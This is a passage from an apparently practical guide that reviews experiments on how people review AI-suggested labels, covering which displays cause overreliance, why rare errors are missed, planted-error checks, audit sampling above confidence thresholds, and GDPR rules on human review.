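Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested displays on the kind of case that a confidence threshold sends to people. Participants judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. A model also searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed on the verdict.

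The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. One group worked without help and each of the others saw a different display. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences:

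| Display | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two such outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

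The 45% is calculated from the other figures, not published. Search results with quotations had a benefit of 8 points and no measurable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the benefit, to about 15 points, but caused a harm of about 16 points. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also lowered accuracy where the model was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

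Quotations caused no measurable harm, but judging by the standard errors for the other displays, a real loss of about five points on the cases the model got wrong would also fit the data. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, not by the quality of its quotations. Good quotations can accompany a wrong verdict, which may be why quotations helped slightly even in those cases.

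If benefit and harm stayed the same on easier sentences, the display with reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than quotations alone once the model was right on more than about 74% of reviewed cases. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotations at higher confidence. But overall accuracy counts missed errors and wrongly rejected labels equally. Where missed errors are worse, as they are for refunds, quotations remain the better choice beyond 74%.

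The display also affects how much to automate. People missed about 36% of the model's errors when shown quotations and about 55% when shown the reasoning and verdicts. In the shop's email-forwarding workflow, those miss rates give break-even probabilities of 0.69 and 0.56, ignoring correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones. The software should therefore handle more cases alone if reviewers have the worse display.

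Accuracy on the whole collection was 91.3% when the model classified sentences with confidence above 0.62 and people shown quotations classified the rest. People working without help reached 89.3%, and the model alone reached 87.7%. The 91.3% figure depends on a majority vote among several people for each sentence. With one person per sentence, as in most business queues, accuracy would be about 89.8%, estimated from the same data. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gains may be smaller on new sentences.

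### Practice and bonus pay

In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice and judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly without help, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer measurably improved their accuracy, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. A display that helps new staff in their first month may therefore have no effect, or do some harm, a few months later.

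Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people working without help, those offered the bonus did better than those who weren't on the sentences that the model got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But even with the bonus, people who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did clearly worse on these sentences than people without help. Earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduce overreliance, so a business can't assume that incentives will or won't reduce it.

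### Full text, retrieved passages or a rationale

Irons and colleagues tested displays on extracted data, which is closer to document processing. Their 162 participants checked 15 answers about three science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three retrieved paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's rationale for the answer.

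| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (approx.) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (approx.) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Reported workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and a manager who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose the rationale. The two approximate rows show what this would cost. They follow from the published averages, because with 30% of answers wrong

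accuracy − share accepted = 0.3 × (2 × share of errors caught − 1)

For the rationale, the left side is 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7%, so people caught only about 40% of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that people shown a rationale did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group.

People would take about 13 minutes longer per 100 answers with the paragraphs than with the rationale. They would catch about 12 more of the 30 errors but also reject about 10 more of the 70 right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. In a refund workflow where a missed error costs $200 and an unnecessary recheck costs $4, catching the 12 errors would save $2,400, and the 10 rechecks would cost $40.

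Overall accuracy also depends on the share of wrong answers. If only 10% were wrong and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 92% with the rationale and 84% with the paragraphs, compared with 90% from accepting every answer unchecked. People with the rationale would still miss six in ten errors.

The participants showed little sign of noticing a problem. All three groups were about equally sure of their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The rationale group trusted the model that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group shown the article and 4.3 in the group shown the paragraphs. A business that chooses a screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer could easily pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

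This was a harsh test of rationales. The researchers had the language model justify even the wrong answers, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants also had no source text to compare with the rationale.

The differences between groups also depended on the type of answer. For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with a rationale. They also seemed more accurate than those with paragraphs, though that gap may be due to chance. A label like "gradual leak" depends on facts scattered over forty pages, so the reviewer should be able to open the whole file from the screen.

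### A rationale next to the evidence

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, all 208 participants could open two source documents beside the model's verdict. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Each person judged eight claims and chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. The model was wrong on half the claims.

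| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

None of these differences between groups was statistically clear. The results seem to conflict with those for rationales alone, which may be because people here could check the rationale against its source. Some did so and reported finding errors in the model's logic. The experiment can't show how much the source documents helped, because every group had them.

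Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a much higher rate than for the linked sources in the earlier experiment, probably because the documents were on the same screen. But explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. If a business wants to keep the explanations, it makes sense to hide them behind a button.

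### Two likely answers, or evidence for and against

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing alternative answers helps people. They used 1,886 questions from nine collections, which ranged from long stories to deception in conversations. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

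On the 122 questions used to measure the result, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. Showing the two labels in random order might reduce this, but the study didn't test it.

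Xu and colleagues describe the uneven gains as overreliance. Under the measures used here, however, the display had a large benefit and no measurable harm, the same pattern Jain and colleagues call ideal for quotations. The two groups disagree about the standard to apply. Both displays are acceptable if the aim is to avoid making reviewers worse, but neither has clearly helped if reviewers are there to catch the model's errors.

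The researchers also had the model split questions into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not improve deception detection. In one kind of case, the model turned a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A checklist for a claim can fail similarly if it covers the date, the room and the damage but omits how long the pipe had leaked.

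Another option, Evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with ordinary explanations when people reported illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. AI errors made people less accurate in choosing the legal provision, but less so with Evaluative AI. It protected less against suggestions entirely outside the scope of the case than against near misses, where the suggested provision was close to the right one. Near misses lowered accuracy the most overall. In the shop, labelling a "duplicate charge" as a "refund request" would be a near miss.

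When the AI was right, people decided more slowly with the protection than with ordinary explanations. Two opposed arguments can also be too much to read. In the fact-verification test, the display that argued for opposite verdicts had twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it.

### What people do with a displayed score

People rely more on a model's verdict when the displayed certainty is high, even if that certainty doesn't predict whether the verdict is correct. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the model was right equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. The study used only eight claims, two for each combination of certainty and correctness, so differences between the claims may explain some of the gap.

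A low confidence score also doesn't necessarily make people careful. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence was 62% or less on all 280 hard sentences, and the screen described such scores as low. People who saw the score with the model's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help on cases the model got wrong.

People can learn how to interpret a misleading confidence score if they quickly find out when they are wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, read the AI's answer and confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The dots gave no clue, so the score was the only useful information. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

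| Displayed score | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher for wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

People shown the inflated score accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, having learned to require a higher score before believing an answer. The reversed score was much harder to use, and 44% of the people who saw it never did much better than guessing.

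This is encouraging for businesses that can't correct their scores, but the task was unusually easy to learn because the scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Their AUROC was about 0.998, whereas the better scores trained by Damani and colleagues reached 0.69 on familiar questions. Even the "standard" score wasn't calibrated, because answers displayed at 70% were right more than 99% of the time. Also, a claims reviewer may learn weeks later, or never, that she accepted a wrong label. A business could imitate the experiment by training reviewers on old cases whose correct labels it knows. The original experiment took people about nine minutes, but reviewers would need many more examples to learn a weaker score.

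Calibrating a score has a less clear effect on what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. They tested five kinds of score, each with 30 people. Isotonic regression had reduced the forecasts' calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone didn't bring people's decisions closely enough into line with the forecasts. A second experiment, about loans, had the same result.

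They got a closer match by also adjusting for how people perceive probabilities. A formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, estimates the perceived probability w of a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The screen would therefore display 90% to make an event feel 79% likely. People's decisions followed these adjusted numbers more closely than any of the others, but their reported trust in the model didn't change.

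A business should be wary of copying this. The experiment measured whether decisions moved with the forecasts but didn't measure whether the decisions improved. A reviewer who learns from feedback would also come to discount the exaggerated numbers. If the automation rule used an adjusted number, software would act on labels that are less reliable than the number indicates.

Nizri and colleagues also describe conflicting results from earlier work. In a 2020 experiment by Y. Zhang and colleagues, displaying confidence helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that overstated confidence made people more accurate because it encouraged them to take the AI's advice. In the quiz-like task of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence weakly predicted whether people switched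 to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

The workflow uses the confidence score mainly to decide which cases a person reviews, so leaving it off the review screen is a reasonable starting point. If reviewers need it to set priorities, the screen should show the corrected score, not the raw one.

### Earlier findings and the reasons they conflict

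Bansal and colleagues had already found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Si and colleagues reported that language models helped people verify claims except when the models were convincingly wrong. Retrieved text avoided that problem. Explaining both sides reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers.

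The 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. As Jain and colleagues summarize it, the combination is more likely to succeed where people are better than the AI, or where the AI does only part of the task. Confidence thresholds can create the first condition by selecting cases where people do better, and having the AI show quotations without a verdict is an example of the second.

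That selection depends on how well the confidence score identifies questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the score did little to identify them, and combining people and the model raised accuracy only from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. Such questions made up just 8.9% of the total, so even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8%.

The relative accuracy of people and the model also explains why pushing people towards the model's answer sometimes helps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answers of an AI that was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every answer. With an explanation added, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence rose over the course of the task. Judging from the published statistics,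 only about 27 people took part. When a model is that much more accurate than people, overstating its confidence, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, can be useful. It would probably do harm on the 280 hard sentences, where people were more accurate than the model.

The time results differ because the two tasks required different work without help. In the data-extraction experiment, people without help had to search a whole article, so showing three paragraphs saved 13 seconds. In the fact-verification experiment, people could already judge a sentence from their own search or knowledge, so every display slowed them down by giving them more to read.

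In a 2023 experiment cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a paper on specialists who score sleep recordings, explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced ones. This fits the results for practised fact-checkers. The form of an explanation can matter even to experts, however. In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, which the same paper cites, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with comparisons to typical examples.

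### What carries over to paid reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, working for minutes or a few hours on unfamiliar material. None of the experiments with detailed results took place in a company's own queue of tickets, invoices or claims. Paid reviewers know their rules, see the same kinds of case every day and may have to answer for mistakes. They may catch errors that a newcomer would miss, and they may need less help from the screen.

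Professionals can also rely too much on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases invented by a language model, and suggest that professionals are most at risk when they lack the time to check. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it. A reviewer with a daily quota has another reason to accept a plausible label.

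People accept more wrong answers when they are shown a persuasive case for one answer, and this is the finding most likely to apply in other settings. The effect appeared in both fact-checking and data extraction, and practice and bonuses didn't remove it. The exact percentages don't carry over to other settings, because 30% to 50% of the model's answers were wrong in several of these tests, and people may check differently in a live queue where errors are rare.

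The display that worked best for fact-verification hid the model's verdict, whereas a normal review screen shows the suggested label. A business could hide the label until the reviewer has chosen her own, then ask her to settle any disagreement between the two. Buçinca and colleagues found that steps that made people think before accepting a suggestion reduced overreliance. But the reviewer can then no longer confirm a correct label at a glance, so hiding it makes more sense for refunds than for forwarding emails.

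A business can test two screens on its own staff before choosing one. It randomly assigns each reviewer to one screen, gives them past cases with settled labels, and calculates accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions. It needs about 385 judgements of wrong suggestions per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 60% to 50%. It needs more if a few reviewers make most of the judgements, because one careless person can then change the result. About 35 such judgements per screen are enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 74% to 40% in the data-extraction experiment.

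## How to run the review queue and check the threshold after launch

A review screen that does well in a trial can still fail in daily use, where reviewers have quotas and nobody tells them which errors they missed.

### How review becomes routine approval

The shop's five reviewers can do 420 five-minute reviews a day. If 1,000 emails reach the queue and the team has to clear it by evening, each email gets 2.1 minutes. Reviewers can then keep up only by accepting labels they haven't properly checked.

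Knight describes the same problem at large US health insurers in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. Software may generate thousands of recommendations a day on claim denials and eligibility. Reviewers study the most complex cases, look for irregularities in the rest and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a time. The software company CureIS Healthcare produced the article, which gives no figures on how often this happens.

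Long queues can also change which cases people check. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which reviewers' time becomes more valuable as the queue grows, so a draft has to look riskier to be worth checking. If a product recall brought the shop more emails and more unusual ones, reviewers would check less just as the AI made more mistakes. This result is not based on observations of reviewers.

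Professionals miss many errors even in a small test. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, the medical reference service epocrates reports, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

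Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

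### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner or want more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

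More reviewers don't always solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed such a cell, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person has probability p of finding the cell, independently of the others, a majority of three finds it with probability

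p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.4, this is only 0.35. Extra votes help only when each person is right more than half the time.

A confidence threshold reduces this problem in the review queue because it sends doubtful cases there, so reviewers see errors often. Among the shop's emails with scores from 0.7 up to 0.9, for example, one label in five was wrong. People are most likely to stop finding errors when they check automated cases or have to approve every recommendation, however confident the model is, because errors are rare in that work. Most of the experiments used images, so their miss rates may not apply to text.

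### Judging a case before seeing the label

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people make an independent judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This seems to reduce overreliance but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images before seeing an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cutoff. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such changes more common, but the resulting estimates seemed further off.

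*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports similar results for people who read X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points for students). The radiologists in Dratsch's study, who saw the suggestion from the start, did 37 to 60 points worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The gap between the two studies is large, but their tasks and measures differ too much for a precise comparison.

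The main drawback of requiring an independent judgement is the time it takes. One of the insurer's forty-page claims takes 30 minutes to review from scratch, compared with an average of 8.5 minutes with good evidence. It makes sense to require independent judgements only for costly decisions and a small random sample of other cases. The random sample also provides labels that the software's suggestions haven't influenced.

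### Planted errors

Airports in many countries insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested planted targets on students searching for rare letters on a screen (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In one experiment, the planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%.

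Most of the gain was for targets like the planted ones. Students found the letter that researchers planted often 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. They found the rarely planted letter 69.9% of the time, up from 66.9%, but that rise could be due to chance. If an insurer plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding wrong dates but not at noticing a misapplied exclusion.

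Planting enough errors to change people's behaviour adds a lot of work. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted or practice displays to every 250 real ones, or 20% more work. Chen and Howe planted enough targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read each image. In their first experiment, people with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. People with planted targets found more real targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in readers' ability to tell images with a target from clear ones. Each experiment had only 13 or 14 first readers, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

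A field experiment by Epping and colleagues had a similar result. On one platform, 290 people competed for prizes by labelling images of blood cells. One image in three had a known answer, and people got feedback on those. When half of the known images showed a cancerous cell, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. Planted errors seem mainly to make people readier to object, which is useful where missing an error is far worse than an unnecessary recheck.

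Becker and colleagues recommend giving reviewers immediate feedback on planted cases, especially the ones they miss. But according to Caruso and colleagues, feedback on every decision can make people more reluctant to report rare targets, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A business should therefore give reviewers feedback on the planted errors but not on every routine approval.

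### Second readers, batch limits and the effort of correcting

A second reviewer adds less if she misses the same errors as the first, and Chen and Howe cite evidence that this often happens. Suppose 1,000 refund emails contain 50 wrong labels and the first reviewer misses 15 of them. A second review of the 965 accepted labels, at $4 each, costs $3,860. If the second reviewer catches 70% of the 15 missed errors, her review pays off when an error costs more than about $370. If she catches only 30%, an error must cost more than about $860. The shop's average refund error costs $200, so a second review isn't worthwhile at either catch rate. An error on a $2,000 refund costs about $880, so a second review of refunds that size pays off at both rates.

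A minimum reading time is unlikely to help much when reviewers miss rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried forced delays, pairs of searchers and several other ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

A reviewer who approves 200 labels in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, too little time to read the cases. The argument for limiting batch approval rests on this arithmetic rather than on an experiment. The business can block batch approval for payments and denials. For less serious errors, it can let a reviewer approve a group of similar cases after checking a random sample of them. Either rule requires more staff time, so the business also has to lower the daily quota, or reviewers will click through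 the cases one by one without reading them.

The screen shouldn't make rejecting a label harder than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to type the right value whenever they rejected one. This half accepted more wrong values than the other half but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Reviewers could reject a label with one click and have a colleague enter the correction, or they could be asked for a reason whether they agree or disagree, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

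### What a low correction rate can mean

The correction rate alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong, because it also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers correct 50 of 1,000 labels, the model could have made about 56 errors, of which they caught 90%, or 200 errors, of which they caught 25%. A high correction rate may also mean that reviewers are changing labels that were right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with the time spent on reviews, the reasons for rejections and a close look at individual cases.

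The time a reviewer takes is only a rough guide to their accuracy. In the emissions experiment, time and accuracy had almost no correlation, though an analysis that adjusted for other factors found that slower people were more accurate.

Planted errors can distinguish between the two explanations. If the business plants 60 wrong labels and reviewers catch 54, the model is probably good. If they catch 15, the reviewers are missing most errors. The number of real errors is roughly

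real errors = corrected errors ÷ share of planted errors caught

In the second case this gives 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200. With only 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 15% to 38%, so the true number could be from about 130 to 340.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes far fewer planted errors than changing their behaviour. If the shop plants errors in 2% of its 420 daily reviews, it has about 160 after 20 working days, at a cost of $640. If the team catches 112 of them, its catch rate is 70%, with a confidence interval of about 62% to 77%, which is narrow enough to judge the team. A single reviewer sees only 32, and if she catches 22, the interval is about 50% to 84%, which is too wide to rank her against her colleagues.

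The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the rules to detect. A business that plants only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch misapplied rules. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer rather than people, uses a better range of errors for financial figures: an outdated period, a year-to-date total, another company's figure, swapped digits and a ratio with the wrong numerator.

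Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, as they did in Chen and Howe's experiment. The software has to remove each planted case before it triggers a payment or a letter.

### The blind spot above the threshold

Nobody reviews the cases above the threshold, so a high-confidence error shows up only if it causes trouble later. Complaints reveal some of these errors, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not complain because they don't know how or fear it will count against them. A customer who receives too large a refund has even less reason to report it.

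*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checking only the cases that an AI flags for errors in US food aid payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, this brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27, so ordinary review helped more when the AI flagged fewer of the errors.

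For a business, the equivalent is an audit sample of automated cases, drawn at random. Suppose the shop automates 10,000 emails in a month, checks 300 of them and finds 3 errors:

estimated error rate = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

estimated errors = 1% × 10,000 = 100

The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 290 errors, so the shop can't conclude from this sample that it meets a 2% limit. To show that with 95% confidence, the sample would have to contain no more than one error. Four times as many checks with the same error rate (12 in 1,200) would narrow the interval to about 0.5% to 1.7%. At $4 a check, the larger audit costs $4,800 instead of $1,200.

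The auditor should classify each email without seeing the software's label. Errors are very rare, and a person who only confirms labels will miss some of them. If she finds three errors but misses 30% of all errors, the estimate is about 4.3 errors in the sample and 143 in the month.

The shop can learn more from the same 300 checks if it takes a larger share from just above the threshold, where errors are more common. It then has to weight the results:

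| Score | Automated emails | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 150 | 6 | 80 |
| Above 0.95 | 8,000 | 150 | 1 | 53 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 7 | 133 |

The estimated error rate is 133 ÷ 10,000, or 1.3%. Dividing 7 by 300 would give 2.3%, which is too high because half of the sample came from the riskiest fifth of the emails.

### Why corrections from the queue are a biased sample

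Labelled cases from the review queue are not enough for retraining the model or resetting the threshold, because they include only cases that scored below the threshold. Suppose customers start to write "chargeback" when they mean a bank dispute, and the model labels these emails "refund request" with a score of 0.97. None of these emails enters the queue, so retraining on reviewers' corrections would not correct this mistake.

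The queue also has a different mix of labels from the full set of emails. If duplicate charges make up 30% of reviewed emails but 8% of all emails, a model trained only on reviewed emails will assign that label too often.

Some of the labels are also wrong. If the model mislabels 750 of 3,000 reviewed emails and reviewers miss 40% of these errors, 300 wrong labels enter the training data as confirmed, and the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. In the field experiment with blood cells, models trained on people's yes-or-no labels picked up most of the bias in those labels. The labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the models missed 24%.

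Queue data can also make a lower threshold look safer than it is. If 92% of the labels in a score range are right and reviewers miss 30% of the wrong ones, they correct only 5.6% of all labels in the range, so it appears to be 94.4% accurate. Queue data can't show whether the threshold should go up, because that depends on the accuracy of cases scoring above it, which aren't in the queue.

The audit sample fills this gap. If the shop audited a random 300 of 10,000 automated emails and reviewed every email that wasn't automated, each audited email represents about 33 automated ones. It should count about 33 times as much as a reviewed email when the shop retrains the model or chooses a new threshold. The labels still have to be right, so reviewers should classify a random part of the queue without seeing the model's suggestion.

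### What calls for a new test

A test result applies to one model, one set of instructions and one kind of work. A change in any of them calls for new measurements:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model version | Rerun the calibration cases, choose the threshold again and test it on new cases |
| Prompt or examples in it | The same |
| Category list or definitions | Relabel the affected cases, then repeat the test |
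| Mix of cases | Label recent cases and repeat the test on them |
| Cost of an error or a review | Recalculate the threshold, then test it if it has moved |
| Review screen, quota or staff | Measure the share of missed errors again and recalculate the threshold |

A vendor's model and the mix of cases can both change without notice. To detect changes in the model, a business can run the same few hundred labelled cases every week and compare the model's labels and scores with those from earlier runs. A sudden shift suggests that the vendor has changed something. To detect changes in the mix of cases, the business can track the automation rate, the spread of scores and the share of each label. This doesn't require newly labelled cases, but the figures can stay the same while accuracy falls, so they don't replace the audit.

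The audit needs a trigger set in advance, because error counts in small samples vary a lot. Seven errors in a sample of 300 is a reasonable trigger, since a true error rate of 1% would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 4%, a monthly audit reaches that trigger more than 95% of the time. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance in any one month is about 39%, so the shop should also add up the results over several months, or use a larger sample if a doubling would be costly.

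### Thresholds lowered to clear a backlog

Teams may also change a threshold without testing it because the queue is too long. An article in Chief Talent Officer describes how this happens in hiring. A tool first summarizes applications and then ranks them. Someone sets a cutoff because recruiters have too many applications to read, and the cutoff later starts to trigger automatic rejections. Nobody approves the overall change, because it happens through small adjustments to settings. The rejected applicants don't appear in anyone's queue, so nobody is likely to notice which ones the tool misjudged.

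The shop could do the same in two steps:

| Threshold | Emails reviewed per 1,000 | Emails with a wrong automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 54 |

Wrong automatic actions have risen more than thirteenfold, and the 2% error limit that the shop tested no longer holds. A manager who watches only the backlog would miss this and see two successes.

To keep staff from lowering the threshold just to clear a backlog, a business can require a named person's approval, a stated reason and a test result for the new value before any change. If an emergency requires a lower threshold, the software can restore the old one after a fixed number of days. The business also has to decide beforehand how staff should handle a backlog, such as by letting less urgent cases wait, because otherwise changing the threshold is the easiest option.

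### What the law requires of human review

Routing a support ticket rarely raises legal questions about human review, but refusing a loan or a medical claim often does. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the business must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

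Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee regularly applies the software's result without any real influence on it. Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to scores in December 2023, in case C-634/21. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused the loan. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insurer therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply to a claim just because an employee makes the final click. But the ruling concerned a prediction about a person, so it doesn't cover a confidence score for the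 total on a company's invoice.

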